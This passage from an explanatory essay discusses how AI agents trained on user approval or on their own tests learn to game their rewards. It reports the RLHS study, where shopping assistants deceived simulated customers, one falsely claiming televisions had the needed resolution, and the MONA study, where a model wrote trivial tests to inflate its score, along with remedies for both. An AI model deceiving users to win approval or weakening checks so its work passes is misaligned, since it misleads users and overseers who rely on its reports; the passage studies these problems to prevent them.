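The calculation requires knowing the true goal. Researchers know it in a simulation, but developers have to rely on what real users say, and users may give their judgment before they have seen the result. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings that simulated customers gave immediately after the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. One assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the resolution a customer needed. The problem shrank when customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the assistant. Similarly, the manager could look at a mock-up of the forecast, with a column for each shop, before approving the reading.

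Another danger arises when the agent's reading becomes the standard for its own work. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a model turn a programming request into tests and then write code, which they graded partly on those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as a set where every answer was the same. Its measured score went up, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. A forecasting agent could similarly propose to predict only the yearly total, which is easier than predicting figures for each shop, and the manager might well agree.

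Farquhar and colleagues stop the later reward from influencing how the model learns the first step. If *r*₁ is the reward for writing the tests and *r*₂ the reward for the code, ordinary training teaches the model to write tests that maximise *r*₁ + *r*₂. Their method, MONA, replaces *r*₂ with *a*₁, an overseer's estimate of how useful the tests will be, made without seeing how the code turns out. The model then gains nothing from making its later work easy, and in the experiment it wrote better tests and better code. They acknowledge that the model still has an incentive to influence the overseer. It may also fail to learn good strategies whose value the overseer cannot see.

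The two remedies conflict. Rewarding a reading by how well the work turns out gives the agent a reason to choose an easy task, while rewarding it by approval alone gives the agent a reason to be vague or persuasive. Developers could instead base the reward on whether the user later says that the agent did the wrong task, regardless of how well the agent did it. Recorded sessions contain many such complaints, but only about misreadings that the user noticed.
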